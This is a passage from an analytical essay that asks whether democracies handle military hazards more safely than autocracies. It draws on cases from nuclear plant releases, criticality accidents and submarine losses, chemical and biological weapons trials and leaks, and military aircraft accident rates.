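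On 2 December 1949 Hanford began deliberately releasing radioactive iodine in an experiment now known as the Green Run. The Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants, so the operators dissolved fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days and turned off the equipment that cleaned the exhaust. Estimates of the release range from about 7,000 to 12,000 curies. The weather was worse than the planners wanted, and contamination on nearby plants went far above Hanford's own limits. Nobody warned local people, who learned of the experiment only in 1986. The Green Run accounted for only 1 or 2 percent of the iodine that Hanford released, so the site's routine operations probably did more harm. A large government study published in 2002 found no link between people's estimated doses from Hanford and thyroid disease.

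Mayak's waste did more obvious damage. Between 1949 and 1956 the plant released 100 petabecquerels (about 2.7 million curies) of radioactive waste into the small Techa river, 95 percent of it in 1950 and 1951. Villagers drank from the river, fished in it and watered their animals there. A flood in spring 1951 spread the contamination over fields where they grazed cattle and made hay. UNSCEAR estimates that the doses received by the most exposed people add up to 6,200 person-sieverts. By 1956 the authorities had moved the people living furthest upstream, but some villagers downstream were still receiving significant doses decades later. Hanford also discharged radioactive cooling water into a river, the Columbia, but it is much bigger than the Techa, and much of the radioactivity was short-lived.

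On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid waste exploded at Mayak. The waste produced its own heat, and the cooling system had failed and was not repaired in time. The operators had poor instruments for checking the tanks. The explosion spread about 2 million curies beyond the plant, over an area where 273,000 people lived. Officials evacuated the worst-hit villages within 7 to 10 days but took up to 18 months to move others, and they did not explain why people had to leave.

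Less than two weeks later, one of Britain's two plutonium reactors caught fire at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England. The staff had been heating the reactor to release energy that had built up in its graphite, a routine procedure, and had too few thermometers to see where it was getting too hot. They were also under pressure because Britain wanted a hydrogen bomb before a test ban made one impossible. To make the materials faster, its engineers had changed the fuel and its containers in ways that reduced the safety margin. UNSCEAR estimates a combined dose of 2,000 person-sieverts, about a third of the dose along the Techa. The government publicly banned milk from the area within days, which reduced people's exposure to iodine. The chimney filters, which builders had added late and at great expense because the physicist John Cockcroft insisted, also helped.

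The milk ban is good evidence that democracies take more care. It worked only because officials told farmers about the radiation, while Soviet evacuees were not told why they had to move. Before these accidents the regimes behaved more alike. UNSCEAR found that production schedules and loose rules on waste raised doses around weapons plants, particularly in the earliest years, and this was true at Hanford as well as Mayak. The worst Soviet dumping took place under Stalin, and Mayak began controlling its releases in the early 1960s. This fits the idea that party autocracies take more care than personalist ones, but the change could also reflect what the engineers had learned.

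### Unplanned chain reactions

If too much plutonium or enriched uranium collects in one place, a chain reaction can start. Such a criticality accident can instantly give anyone nearby a fatal dose of radiation, though it does not explode like a bomb. Plants prevent these accidents by limiting how much material each container holds and by using narrow containers, which let more neutrons escape.

*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), compiled by American and Russian specialists, is the best available count of criticality accidents at processing plants. It describes 22 accidents, which killed nine people in total. Thirteen of the accidents were Soviet or Russian, seven American, one British and one Japanese. The Russian information came from original notes and interviews with people who had personal knowledge of the accidents.

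| Period | Soviet Union or Russia | United States | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1957 | 2 (1953, 1957) | 0 | 0 |
| 1958–1964 | 6 (1958, 1960, 1961, 1962, two in 1963) | 6 (two in 1958, 1959, 1961, 1962, 1964) | 0 |
| 1965–1970 | 3 (two in 1965, 1968) | 0 | 1 (Britain, 1970) |
| 1971–1999 | 2 (1978, 1997) | 1 (1978) | 1 (Japan, 1999) |

The two superpowers had six accidents each between 1958 and 1964, when both were rapidly expanding production. The Soviet total is higher because of accidents before and after those years. The difference might also be due to chance. If each of the 20 American and Soviet or Russian accidents had been equally likely to occur in either country, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 would happen about one time in four.

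Exposure also explains some of the gap. The Soviet Union and Russia made roughly 145 tonnes of plutonium for weapons, and the United States made about 103. That is 9.0 accidents per 100 tonnes at Soviet and Russian plants and 6.8 at American ones, which reduces the ratio from nearly two to one to about 1.3 to one. Tonnage is a crude measure of exposure because several accidents involved uranium, and the risk depends on how often workers moved dangerous amounts by hand. The Soviet count may also be incomplete, because the Mayak building where the 1953 accident happened had no alarm and a weaker chain reaction could have gone unnoticed.

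McLaughlin and colleagues also describe 38 criticality accidents in laboratories and research reactors, of which 26 were American and six Soviet or Russian. American physicists started earlier, did many experiments and published even harmless accidents, so the higher count doesn't mean that they were more reckless. Some of the 38 were tests that released more energy than planned. The Soviet Union and Russia had more accidents in plants, but the United States had more overall, by 33 to 19, so which country's record looks worse depends on which accidents are counted.

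The accidents had similar causes in every country. In 1965 a worker at Mayak telephoned the laboratory for the uranium content of batch 1726 and got the figure for batch 1826, which contained about 138 times less, so he put more than seven times the permitted amount into a tank. In 1968 workers there improvised with hoses and a glass bottle to move plutonium solution into a 60-litre container that their rules forbade. This set off a chain reaction that gave one of them a severe dose. The shift supervisor then deceived the radiation safety officer to get back into the room, disturbed the container and set off another chain reaction, which killed him. In 1999, in democratic Japan, workers at Tokaimura poured uranium solution from buckets into an unsuitable tank to save time, and two of them died.

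McLaughlin and colleagues found that every accident had several causes, and that human action was the dominant one. They also thought that supervisors, senior managers and regulators shared responsibility for each accident. Accidents became about ten times rarer after the mid-1960s, which they credit to specialist safety staff and the replacement of wide vessels. In the two or three years after its 1965 accident, Mayak replaced about 94 percent of its process equipment with vessels of a safer shape, without any public pressure. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) also mentions formal standards and the sharing of lessons between plants. It dates the last such accident in the United States to 1978 and the last reported anywhere to 1999. The criticality record supports the view that organisations and production pressure matter more than regime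 type, since the Soviet plants were at most somewhat worse and both countries learned from their accidents.

### Reactors at sea

The difference between the superpowers was much greater in submarines. The Soviet Union was behind the United States and built its first nuclear submarines in a hurry. In July 1961 a reactor cooling pipe burst on the K-19, which had no backup cooling system. Sailors went into the reactor compartment to build one, and eight of them died within weeks. A leak from the K-27's experimental reactor killed nine men in 1968. In 1985 a submarine reactor exploded during refuelling near Vladivostok, killing ten.

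The US Navy says it has never had a reactor accident. Outsiders can't check this completely, but the Navy would have struggled to hide deaths like those on the K-19 from the families and the press. Democracy alone does not explain the Navy's record, since a small US Army reactor in Idaho exploded in January 1961 and killed its three operators. The reactor's design meant that pulling a single control rod too far by hand could start a runaway chain reaction. In the Navy, by contrast, Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the reactor programme for three decades, chose the officers himself and could overrule contractors.

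The loss of a whole submarine is harder to conceal than a reactor accident. *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* (Cox, 2018) lists both countries' accidents. Cox, who directs the Navy's history office, warns that such a list gives a distorted impression because it leaves out thousands of safe patrols. The United States has lost two nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* in 1963, with 129 people aboard, and the *Scorpion* in 1968, with 99.

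The Soviet Union lost the K-8 after a fire in 1970, the K-219 after an explosion in a missile tube in 1986 and the K-278 after a fire in 1989. The K-429 sank during a test dive in 1983, but the navy raised it. Together with other fires and collisions, these accidents killed more than 150 men on Soviet nuclear submarines between 1969 and 1991. Cox lists only one American death on nuclear submarines in those years, a captain washed overboard in a storm. The Soviet fleet was somewhat larger, but American submarines spent much more of their time at sea, so adjusting for total time at sea would widen the gap.

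The *Thresher*, the first submarine of a new class, sank during a deep dive after an overhaul. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a seawater pipe had probably failed and let in water, which shut down the reactor. Without power, the crew could not drive the submarine to the surface, and ice may have blocked the valves needed to blow water out of its tanks. Some acoustic experts doubt this account, because a leak at that depth would have made a loud noise and recordings of the sinking contain no such noise.

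Without waiting to settle the cause, the Navy reviewed how it designed, built and operated submarines, and in December 1963 it set up a programme called SUBSAFE, which covers the parts that keep water out and allow a submarine to surface after flooding. Engineers must show with written evidence, not just a supervisor's word, that each part meets its specification and has passed its tests, and no submarine can be fully certified without that evidence. NAVSEA, the naval command that runs the programme, says its records can trace a metal back to its quarry. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* named SUBSAFE as one of three programmes that could be models for NASA.

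NAVSEA counts 16 American submarines lost outside combat between the First World War and 1963, and one since. Thresher Base, a submarine veterans' group, calculates that the Navy lost one every three years before SUBSAFE. This comparison exaggerates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the early losses were small, primitive boats that collided with ships or flooded in the 1910s and 1920s. Cox's list has only three submarines lost at sea in service between the end of the Second World War and 1963, or about one every six years. At that rate the Navy would have lost about ten more by 2026, so losing only one is still a great improvement. But the fleet has shrunk since the Cold War, and better designs would probably have prevented some losses without SUBSAFE.

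The one submarine lost since then, the *Scorpion*, did not have SUBSAFE certification. The Navy had postponed the full programme of safety work to get the submarine back to sea sooner. Investigators never agreed on why it sank, so SUBSAFE might not have saved it. But the delay shows that an established democracy could still put off safety work when it needed ships.

Submarines are the best evidence in this comparison for the view that democracies take more care, but they don't show that voters were the reason. The *Thresher* disaster was public from the start, which made it hard for the Navy to carry on as before, but naval engineers created the safety programme that followed, and it depended on the habits that high reliability theorists describe. The Soviet navy was also poorer, had less experienced crews and was trying to catch up. Russia's record did not improve at once when it began to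 hold competitive elections. In August 2000 a torpedo exploded aboard the *Kursk*, and all 118 men died, including 23 who survived the explosions and waited in a rear compartment.

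## Chemical and biological weapons trials

Scientists working on chemical weapons exposed people on purpose, to learn how well masks and antidotes worked and how a small dose would affect a soldier, whereas radiation exposure in the nuclear programmes was mostly a by-product. Voters in Britain and the United States knew almost nothing about these experiments or the biological weapons programmes that ran alongside them, so both are a good test of whether democratic rules protect people when the public isn't watching. It is plausible that democracies' laboratories were no safer than those of other states but that their programmes were easier to stop, which would partly support both the accountability argument and its critics.

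### Porton Down and the death of Ronald Maddison

Since 1916, more than 20,000 volunteers have taken part in studies at Porton Down, Britain's chemical and biological defence centre, according to *The Truth About Porton Down*, a statement by Dstl, the government laboratory that now runs the site. The historian Ulf Schmidt estimates that scientists carried out up to 30,000 experiments on more than 14,000 servicemen between 1945 and 1989. He told The Independent that most of the men knew too little to give proper consent. Some later said they had thought they were helping to find a cure for the common cold.

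Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old leading aircraftman, died in May 1953 after scientists put the nerve agent sarin on two layers of cloth covering his forearm. Nine days earlier, another volunteer had fallen into a coma in a similar test. The scientists lowered the dose and carried on, when a careful programme would have stopped to find out why a healthy young man had nearly died.

The government made the trials safer without making them public. The head of the establishment told Parliament that independent scientists had investigated the death and drawn up new guidelines, and that no volunteer died in the next 40 years (Hansard 1994). An internal committee had to approve each study, but its list of approved studies remained classified, and only the people running the programme could see it (Hansard 1996).

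Sir Ian Kennedy, an ethics expert, assessed the trials for a historical survey that the Ministry of Defence published in 2006. Leigh Day's *Porton Down tests declared unethical* (2006), a statement by a law firm representing the veterans, reports that he found "serious departures" from the standards of the time. His main concern was tests of nerve agents on bare skin between 1951 and 1953, but he also questioned experiments that continued into the 1970s. Dstl still maintains that the programme always met the highest ethical standards of its day.

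Researchers have looked for lasting harm by comparing 18,276 Porton veterans with 17,600 servicemen who never went there (King's Centre for Military Health Research). They chose the comparison group from men whose service numbers were next to the volunteers' (*Sarin exposure, mortality and cancer incidence in UK military veterans*). In 2009 they reported that the death rate was about 6 percent higher among the Porton veterans, but cancer was no more common.

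### Secret rules at Edgewood

The US Army ran a similar programme at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, with about 7,000 volunteers between 1955 and 1975. Some received only placebos or tested equipment (Military Health System, *Edgewood Arsenal Chemical Agent Exposure Studies*, 2015). The Army swore the volunteers to secrecy (American Homefront Project, *Decades After Secret Chemical Tests, Veterans Await Notification and Medical Care*, 2018). It gave LSD to 741 soldiers, according to a National Research Council report.

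On paper, the volunteers had strong protection. In June 1953 the Army adopted a modified version of the Nuremberg Code, the principles American judges set out after trying Nazi doctors. The code requires voluntary, informed consent. The Army's version covered chemical, biological and radiological tests and required the Secretary of the Army to approve every project.

Two Army investigators, James Taylor and William Johnson, found in 1975 that officials had often got around these rules (summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Veterans at Risk*, 1993). The rules didn't specify which experiments needed approval, which allowed "selective compliance". In August 1953 officials sent seven projects to the Secretary but left out a field exercise in Alabama, which they classed as ordinary duty. In that exercise, the Army tested ways of decontaminating soldiers who had not volunteered and did not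 know what was happening. Officials later treated tests of stronger nerve agents as extensions of projects approved years before. In 1959 the Secretary gave blanket approval to all research on non-lethal incapacitating agents.

Taylor and Johnson put most of the blame on secrecy, which covered even the guidelines. Because the rules were secret, soldiers could not insist on them, and legislators and reporters could not ask whether officials were following them. The courts also gave soldiers little help. In 1958, Sergeant James Stanley volunteered to test protective clothing, and researchers secretly gave him LSD. He sued, and in 1987 the Supreme Court ruled that soldiers could not claim damages for such injuries, extending its reasoning in the *Feres* case.

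The Army did take some care to limit physical harm. Its researchers based the first doses on levels known to be safe in animals and treated volunteers who fell ill, and a later study found no significant long-term effects. Patients in a New York psychiatric hospital were less well protected. Harold Blauer, who had gone there for depression, died in January 1953 after doctors working under an Army contract injected him with an experimental drug unrelated to his treatment.

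### Tests in the open air

Both democracies also released substances where people who had not volunteered could breathe them in. Between 1953 and 1976, British scientists secretly sprayed material from the air to learn how a biological attack might spread across the country. Dstl says that two independent reviews found no harm to the population. In 1950, the US Navy sprayed bacteria that it considered harmless over San Francisco. Eleven patients at a hospital there then developed infections with the same species, and one died. Nobody has proved that the spray caused the infections, and the courts rejected a claim by the dead patient's family.

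The Pentagon carried out about 50 tests on ships and land between 1962 and 1973 as Project 112. Nearly 6,000 service members took part. Most of the ship trials used harmless substitutes, but some used real nerve agents or live pathogens, with crews in protective equipment or sealed compartments. Some sailors did not know they were part of a test. Later studies for the government found no clear evidence that the trials damaged their health.

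In the most alarming British case, the trawler *Carella* sailed through a cloud of plague bacteria during a trial off the Scottish coast in September 1952. Officials decided not to warn the crew and had naval vessels follow the boat discreetly, listening for a call for a doctor. Nobody fell ill, but if anyone had, the secrecy could have delayed treatment and let the disease spread ashore.

### The sheep in Skull Valley

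On 13 March 1968 a jet sprayed nerve agent over Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah. The next day sheep began dying in Skull Valley, about 30 miles away. Some 6,400 died within a week, and ranchers or officials slaughtered about 600 more (Axios' *Flashback*, 2024). The Army said it had run no recent hazardous tests, and it kept to this denial until 21 March, when Senator Frank Moss of Utah released a Pentagon document confirming the test (*That Time the Military Accidentally Killed Thousands of Sheep*, 2026). Ranchers complained that they had lost the chance to treat their animals.

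The Army probably did kill the sheep. Its own investigation found probable traces of nerve agent where they had died, and researchers at Edgewood concluded in 1970 that the evidence implicating the nerve agent was "incontrovertible", according to a presentation by the Washington Poison Center. Al Mauroni, who directed an Air Force centre for the study of unconventional weapons, doubts that the Army was responsible and thinks an illegal farm chemical could have been the cause. Writing for West Point's Modern War Institute (2018), he notes that Dugway's scientists had rehearsed with harmless substitutes, placed detectors miles downwind and accounted for 98 percent of the agent. No people or other animals fell ill, and sheep that the scientists dosed afterwards showed different symptoms. If the Army was responsible, a test that its scientists had planned with some care still went wrong, and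 different weather could have carried the agent to a town.

### Smallpox at Aralsk

The Soviet Union tested biological weapons on Vozrozhdeniye, an island in the Aral Sea. In *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan, and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, Tucker and Zilinskas (2002) note that the wind in the testing season usually blew south, where the mainland was about 125 kilometres away, and judge the risk to populated areas extremely low. But boats used the sea, and because of military secrecy their crews did not know why the island was dangerous.

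In July 1971 a research ship, the *Lev Berg*, left the port of Aralsk to survey the sea. A 24-year-old fisheries expert on board caught smallpox, which had not occurred in the Soviet Union for ten years, and infected her brother when she came home. Ten people fell ill. A young woman and two babies, all unvaccinated, died. Doctors took about six weeks to recognise the disease. Officials then vaccinated nearly 50,000 people in less than two weeks, isolated hundreds and stopped almost all traffic in and out of the city. They did not tell the World Health Organization, although an international agreement required them to. Local investigators did not know what the military was doing on the island and suspected that the virus had come from Afghanistan.

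A Kazakh scientist, Bakyt Atshabar, gave the secret medical report to American researchers in 2001. Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia, interviewed survivors and retraced the ship's route. The report said that the first patient fell ill on 6 August, but Zelicoff put it at 11 or 12 August. Smallpox symptoms usually appear about 12 days after infection, so by his dating she would have caught it around 30 July, when the ship was crossing the sea south of the island. Petr Burgasov, a retired general prominent in the programme, said that a smallpox test had killed civilians and that a research boat had come within 15 kilometres of the island, closer than the rules allowed (RFE/RL). Rigdon and Fricker, who re-examined the case, call the evidence linking the first patient to a weapons test circumstantial. No record of the test has become public, so the link is probable but unproven.

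### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

The evidence about the next Soviet accident is much stronger. In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. After Western newspapers reported the deaths, American intelligence analysts went back to old satellite images and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, according to the National Security Archive. The images suggested an accident but could not show how people had caught the disease.

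Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, heard the Soviet explanation from doctors in 1988 and found it plausible. He went to Sverdlovsk with a team in 1992 and returned in 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports their findings. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used a government list of 68 dead, gravestones, pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies, and interviews with families. They worked out where 66 patients had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April. Sixty had been in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from Compound 19. Livestock had died in six villages farther south along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

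The team inferred the date from five military reservists who lived elsewhere but had attended classes inside the strip, starting on 2 April. Weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and rarely did so again that month. The first people fell ill two days later. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped from the military facility on 2 April. They listed 66 deaths and 11 survivors, but other estimates of the death toll are higher, including Tucker and Zilinskas's figure of at least 85.

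The cause was a maintenance error that could happen in any country. Workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it, so the machinery ran for hours without one (*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*). The military then failed to notify civilian authorities (Dawn), and doctors did not identify anthrax until 11 April. At least 27 of the 66 people in Meselson's table fell ill after that date. A warning on 2 April would have given doctors more than a week to start treating them with antibiotics before they had symptoms. Instead, officials burned uninspected meat and had stray dogs shot. The British government, by contrast, banned local milk within days of the Windscale fire in 1957.

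### Were democratic laboratories safer?

Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the American biological programme, recorded 456 infections among its workers between 1943 and 1969, three of them fatal. Its safety staff developed sealed cabinets and other equipment that civilian laboratories later adopted. Tucker and Zilinskas mention a Soviet scientist who caught plague in 1937 and infected two other people, all three of whom died, and a virologist, Nikolay Ustinov, who died in 1988 after pricking himself with a contaminated needle. By the late 1980s the Soviet programme employed some 60,000 people, many times more than Fort Detrick ever did. Nobody outside Russia has a full count of its infections, so it is impossible to say which programme's workers were safer.

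Civilians fared worse in the Soviet Union. Soviet biological weapons work killed at least 66 people at Sverdlovsk and probably three more at Aralsk, while no civilian death has been firmly linked to an American or British open-air trial. Luck explains some of the difference, since the crew of the trawler *Carella* could easily have caught plague from a British trial. The United States had also ended its biological weapons programme a decade before the Sverdlovsk deaths.

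### How the programmes ended

The sheep deaths had immediate political effects because ranchers, a governor and a senator could object publicly. According to Utah History to Go's *Chemical Weapons Testing Created Controversy at Dugway*, the deaths came as the environmental movement was beginning and Americans were protesting against the Vietnam War. In 1969 a leak of chemical weapons on Okinawa sickened more than 20 American soldiers. That November, 20 months after the sheep deaths, Congress banned open-air tests of lethal chemical and biological agents in the United States unless the secretary of defence found them necessary for national security, the surgeon general reviewed their safety and the president gave Congress 30 days' notice. Mauroni complains that the law has kept the armed forces from checking their computer models against real conditions, so they don't know how long a contaminated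 air base would stay dangerous.

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced offensive biological weapons. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* attributes this to growing pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. His advisers also saw little military use for biological weapons in a country that had nuclear ones, so he gave up little by renouncing them. The United States kept its chemical weapons, which the armed forces valued more, and started making them again in 1987, even though the Dugway accident had involved chemical weapons. Britain had closed its chemical and biological weapons programme in the 1950s without a comparable public campaign. The US Army continued its experiments on soldiers at Edgewood until 1975, when it suspended them after Congress and the press found out about them.

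The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing these weapons, in April 1972. At about the same time, its leaders ordered a large expansion of their programme. National Defense University's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* links the expansion to powerful new discoveries in biology. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation with about 40 sites. The programme continued after the deaths at Sverdlovsk, and the military moved anthrax production to Kazakhstan. Soviet citizens did not know about the programme, and foreign governments knew little. Tucker and Zilinskas found that American intelligence first learned of Soviet work on smallpox weapons in 1989, from a defector.

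Mikhail Gorbachev began to scale back the Soviet biological weapons programme by secret decree in the late 1980s, and Boris Yeltsin ordered its closure in April 1992, 13 years after the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak. Gorbachev's decision shows that the leader of a party autocracy could cut such a programme without public pressure. But the military's biological institutes have stayed closed to outsiders, and the US State Department has concluded that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Moscow denies.

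## Military aircraft accidents

Unlike weapons laboratories, air forces record their exposure to danger exactly, in flight hours. This makes military aviation the best field for comparing accident rates across regimes, as long as a state publishes both its flight hours and its crash numbers. The United States publishes more of this data than most states, and its accident rates have changed greatly under the same political system.

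### American rates to 2026

The American armed forces call accidents mishaps and sort them by severity. According to the Air Force Safety Center's *Mishap Investigation Process*, a Class A mishap kills or permanently and totally disables someone, destroys an aircraft or costs at least $2.5 million. A Class B mishap costs at least $600,000, causes a permanent partial disability or puts three or more people in hospital. Classes C to E cover lesser harm, down to events that cost almost nothing but may reveal a hazard. The services calculate mishap rates per 100,000 flight hours. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the Navy had 12 Class A aviation mishaps in about 750,000 flight hours, a rate of 1.6.

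Changes in the dollar threshold for classifying accidents make it difficult to compare counts over long periods. According to the Department of Defense's *Revision to Cost Thresholds for Accident Severity Classification* (2009), the Pentagon raised the threshold from $500,000 to $1 million in 1989 to allow for inflation, and it has risen since. Counts for a given year can also change later. In November 2025 the Naval Safety Command (2025) listed 14 Navy mishaps for fiscal year 2025, but by August 2026 it listed 12.

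Senator Elizabeth Warren obtained these Class A rates per 100,000 flight hours from the Pentagon. They cover crewed aircraft, and the 2024 figures stop at the end of July.

| Service | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 (ten months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 1.72 | 1.14 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.90 |
| Marine Corps | 1.33 | 0.41 | 3.51 | 2.89 | 3.91 |
| Navy | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.98 | 0.91 | 1.76 |
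| Army | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| All services | 1.30 | 1.08 | 1.64 | 1.48 | 2.02 |

*Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (Toropin and Kessler, 2025) used these figures to report that the overall rate had risen 55 percent in four years. The true rise was probably smaller. The Naval Safety Command (2026) now lists only three Marine and nine Navy mishaps for 2024, which implies rates of about 1.4 rather than 3.91 for the Marines and about 1.2 rather than 1.76 for the Navy. The Army and Air Force did have a bad year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* counted 54 Class A mishaps across the armed forces in 2024, the most since 2018, and 39 in 2025.

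The services' rates then diverged. By late May 2026 the Air Force had its lowest rate of the decade. The Navy's rate had reached 2.09 by 11 August, against a ten-year average of 1.31. It finished the fiscal year with 16 mishaps, the most since 2014 (Walsh, 2026, *Navy Class A Aviation Mishaps Reach Decade High*). Some of this is chance. If the Navy's underlying risk had stayed at its ten-year average of 10.7 mishaps a year, it would still have had 16 or more in about one year out of 13.

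John Nance, a former military pilot, told Toropin and Kessler that busier operations and the flying time crews lost during the pandemic had probably both contributed. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, blamed Congress for passing budgets late, which delays money for flying hours and maintenance. The Pentagon set up a task force on the problem in January 2026.

The US Air Force had about 44 major accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 1947, more than 20 times its rate in 2024. Definitions have changed since then, but that can't account for most of the decline.

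### The Starfighter and the MiG-21

Comparing countries that flew the same aircraft removes much of the effect of differences in technology. Fifteen countries flew the F-104 Starfighter, an American jet of the 1950s with tiny wings and a very high landing speed. West Germany, where people called the jet the widow-maker, lost 292 of its 916, and 116 pilots died.

| Country | Regime at the time | F-104s lost | Losses per 100,000 hours |
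|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Democracy | 292 of 916 | About 15 |
| Italy (to 1997) | Democracy | 137 of about 360 | 14.7 |
| Canada | Democracy | About 110 of 235 | Not available |
| United States | Democracy | Over half | About 30 (Class A) |
| Taiwan | Party autocracy until the late 1980s | Over 100 of about 250 | Not available |
| Spain | Personalist autocracy | 0 of 21 | 0 |

West Germany's aircraft flew nearly two million hours, so its notorious record was no worse per hour than Italy's. Canada lost a larger share of its fleet, but it flew each aircraft about three times as many hours as West Germany did, so its hourly rate may well have been lower. The American rate was roughly double West Germany's, partly because it also includes badly damaged aircraft and partly because the Americans flew the earliest models, which had unreliable engines.

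West Germany's worst years were the mid-1960s, when it lost more than 20 Starfighters in a single year. It had had no air force for a decade after 1945 and was expanding its new one very fast. The government had also asked for a heavier version of the aircraft, a light high-altitude fighter, so that it could carry bombs at low level. Pilots who had learned to fly it in the clear skies of Arizona then had to fly it in fog and rain at home. The press and the parliamentary opposition took up the deaths, and in 1966 the government replaced the head of the air force with Johannes Steinhoff, who improved training, maintenance and the ejection seats. Losses fell. Accountability worked here, but by then about 60 aircraft had crashed and 35 pilots had died.

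Spain and Taiwan, both autocracies, had very different accident records with the Starfighter. Spain, under Francisco Franco, flew the aircraft for about 17,000 hours without losing one. At Italy's loss rate, it would have lost two or three on average, with about a one in twelve chance of losing none. Spanish pilots had easier work than West German pilots, mostly intercepting aircraft at high altitude in good weather. Taiwan, a party autocracy for most of the aircraft's service there, lost a larger share of its fleet than West Germany did, and that share was much closer to Canada's than to Spain's.

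India's record with Soviet-designed fighters shows that a democracy can tolerate a known problem for decades. In 2012 the defence minister told Parliament that accidents since the early 1970s had destroyed 482 of the 872 MiGs India had bought and killed 171 pilots and 39 civilians. Most were MiG-21s, which were fast and unforgiving and entered service in the 1960s. Young pilots moved to them almost straight from slow training aircraft. An official committee recommended buying an advanced jet trainer in 1982, but India did not order one until 2004 or receive it until about 2008. Newspapers and members of Parliament complained about the crashes throughout. India retired the MiG-21 in September 2025.

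The Indian air force's accident rate fell by about 70 percent with no change of regime, from 9.3 per 100,000 flying hours in 2000–2005 to 2.7 in 2017–2022, according to defence ministry figures. India defines accidents somewhat differently from how the United States defines Class A mishaps, so the two countries' rates are hard to compare.

### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. The US Marines wanted it badly because it would carry troops faster and farther than any helicopter. A prototype crashed in 1991 because of faulty wiring, and another crashed in 1992, killing seven people. In April 2000, after the airflow tests that Scharre describes were cancelled, an Osprey crashed and killed 19 Marines.

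That November, weeks before a decision on full production was due, the Pentagon test office judged that the Osprey could do its job but was too unreliable and hard to maintain to be suitable for service. In December another Osprey crashed in North Carolina after a hydraulic leak and a software fault, killing four Marines.

In January 2001 an anonymous mechanic sent the Navy secretary's office and the CBS programme *60 Minutes* a letter and a tape recording. On the tape the commander of the Osprey training squadron told his Marines to falsify maintenance records so that the aircraft would look more reliable until the production decision. The Marine Corps removed him and later disciplined officers in the unit. The mechanic could turn to outsiders, which fits the accountability argument. But the commander wanted the false records to satisfy tests that Congress had strengthened, so independent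 testing can also give people a reason to cheat.

The Pentagon grounded the Osprey for about 17 months while engineers rerouted the hydraulic lines and rewrote the software. Test pilots then flew the airflow tests the programme had skipped. In 2005 the test office found the aircraft suitable, and the Pentagon approved full production.

Between March 2022 and November 2023 four Ospreys crashed, killing 20 service members. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) and a review by the Navy's aviation command, both released in December 2025, found that the programme had known about serious risks for years. Half of the 28 unresolved risks particular to the Osprey had been open for about nine years or more. The Navy's reviewers wrote that the aircraft's "cumulative risk posture" had been growing since it entered service (Newsday). They also found that staff often identified risks but did not work to remove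 them (The Air Current). One problem was flawed metal in the gearboxes that drive the rotors (The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025)).

A gearbox failure contributed to the worst of these crashes, off Japan in November 2023. In *Osprey Aircraft*, her GAO testimony to Congress, Moldafsky (2026) said that the programme office had not shared its earlier assessments of gearbox risk with the services, so they could not adjust their training. The three services that fly the Osprey held no joint conference on its emergency procedures from 2020 to 2025. Squadrons had listed overworked mechanics and inexperienced crews among their main safety concerns, but the programme office treated these as outside its remit.

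How dangerous the Osprey is depends on which mishaps one counts. Moldafsky combined Classes A and B and found that the Marines' rate rose from 8.58 per 100,000 hours in 2015–2022 to 13.93 in 2023 and 2024. The Air Force's rose from 50.58 to 88.74, but it has only about 50 Ospreys, so a few accidents change its rate a lot. A commenter on cdrsalamander's naval blog, in *Time for an Aviation Safety Stand Down?*, noted that the Marine Osprey's Class A rate for 2015–2024 was 2.56, slightly below the Marine average of 2.67. Both findings can be right, because most of the Osprey's serious accidents fall in Class B. Laird (2025), in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, also thinks GAO was unfair and blames underfunding and weaker training across all the fleets. GAO's own evidence partly supports him, since 138 of the 242 causes that investigators reported were human error and 73 were failed equipment.

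Fixes to the Osprey have been slow. The Pentagon accepted all five of GAO's recommendations, but all were still open in July 2026, when the Marines received the last of their 359 Ospreys (Sampson, 2026, *US Marine Corps welcomes delivery of final MV-22B Osprey*). Some repairs will run into the 2030s, according to Defense One (2025). The programme has ordered more kits to monitor gearbox vibration.

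Congress has also struggled to find out what went wrong. The Air Force keeps its safety investigators' reports from the public so that witnesses will speak frankly, but it may release the findings of a separate accident board. In June 2024 members of Congress were still waiting for Osprey documents (Copp (2024), in *Congress still waiting on Osprey crash, safety documents from Pentagon*). In December 2025 Congress passed a law requiring the Pentagon to hand over three years of findings from its internal safety investigations.

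### What Moscow and Beijing publish

The Soviet Union published no accident rate for its military aircraft. Its service journals described crashes as lessons for pilots but usually omitted dates and places, and Western analysts gathered what information they could from these articles and from defectors. Russian officials have sometimes announced that the rate had improved, without releasing the list of accidents and flight hours needed to check this.

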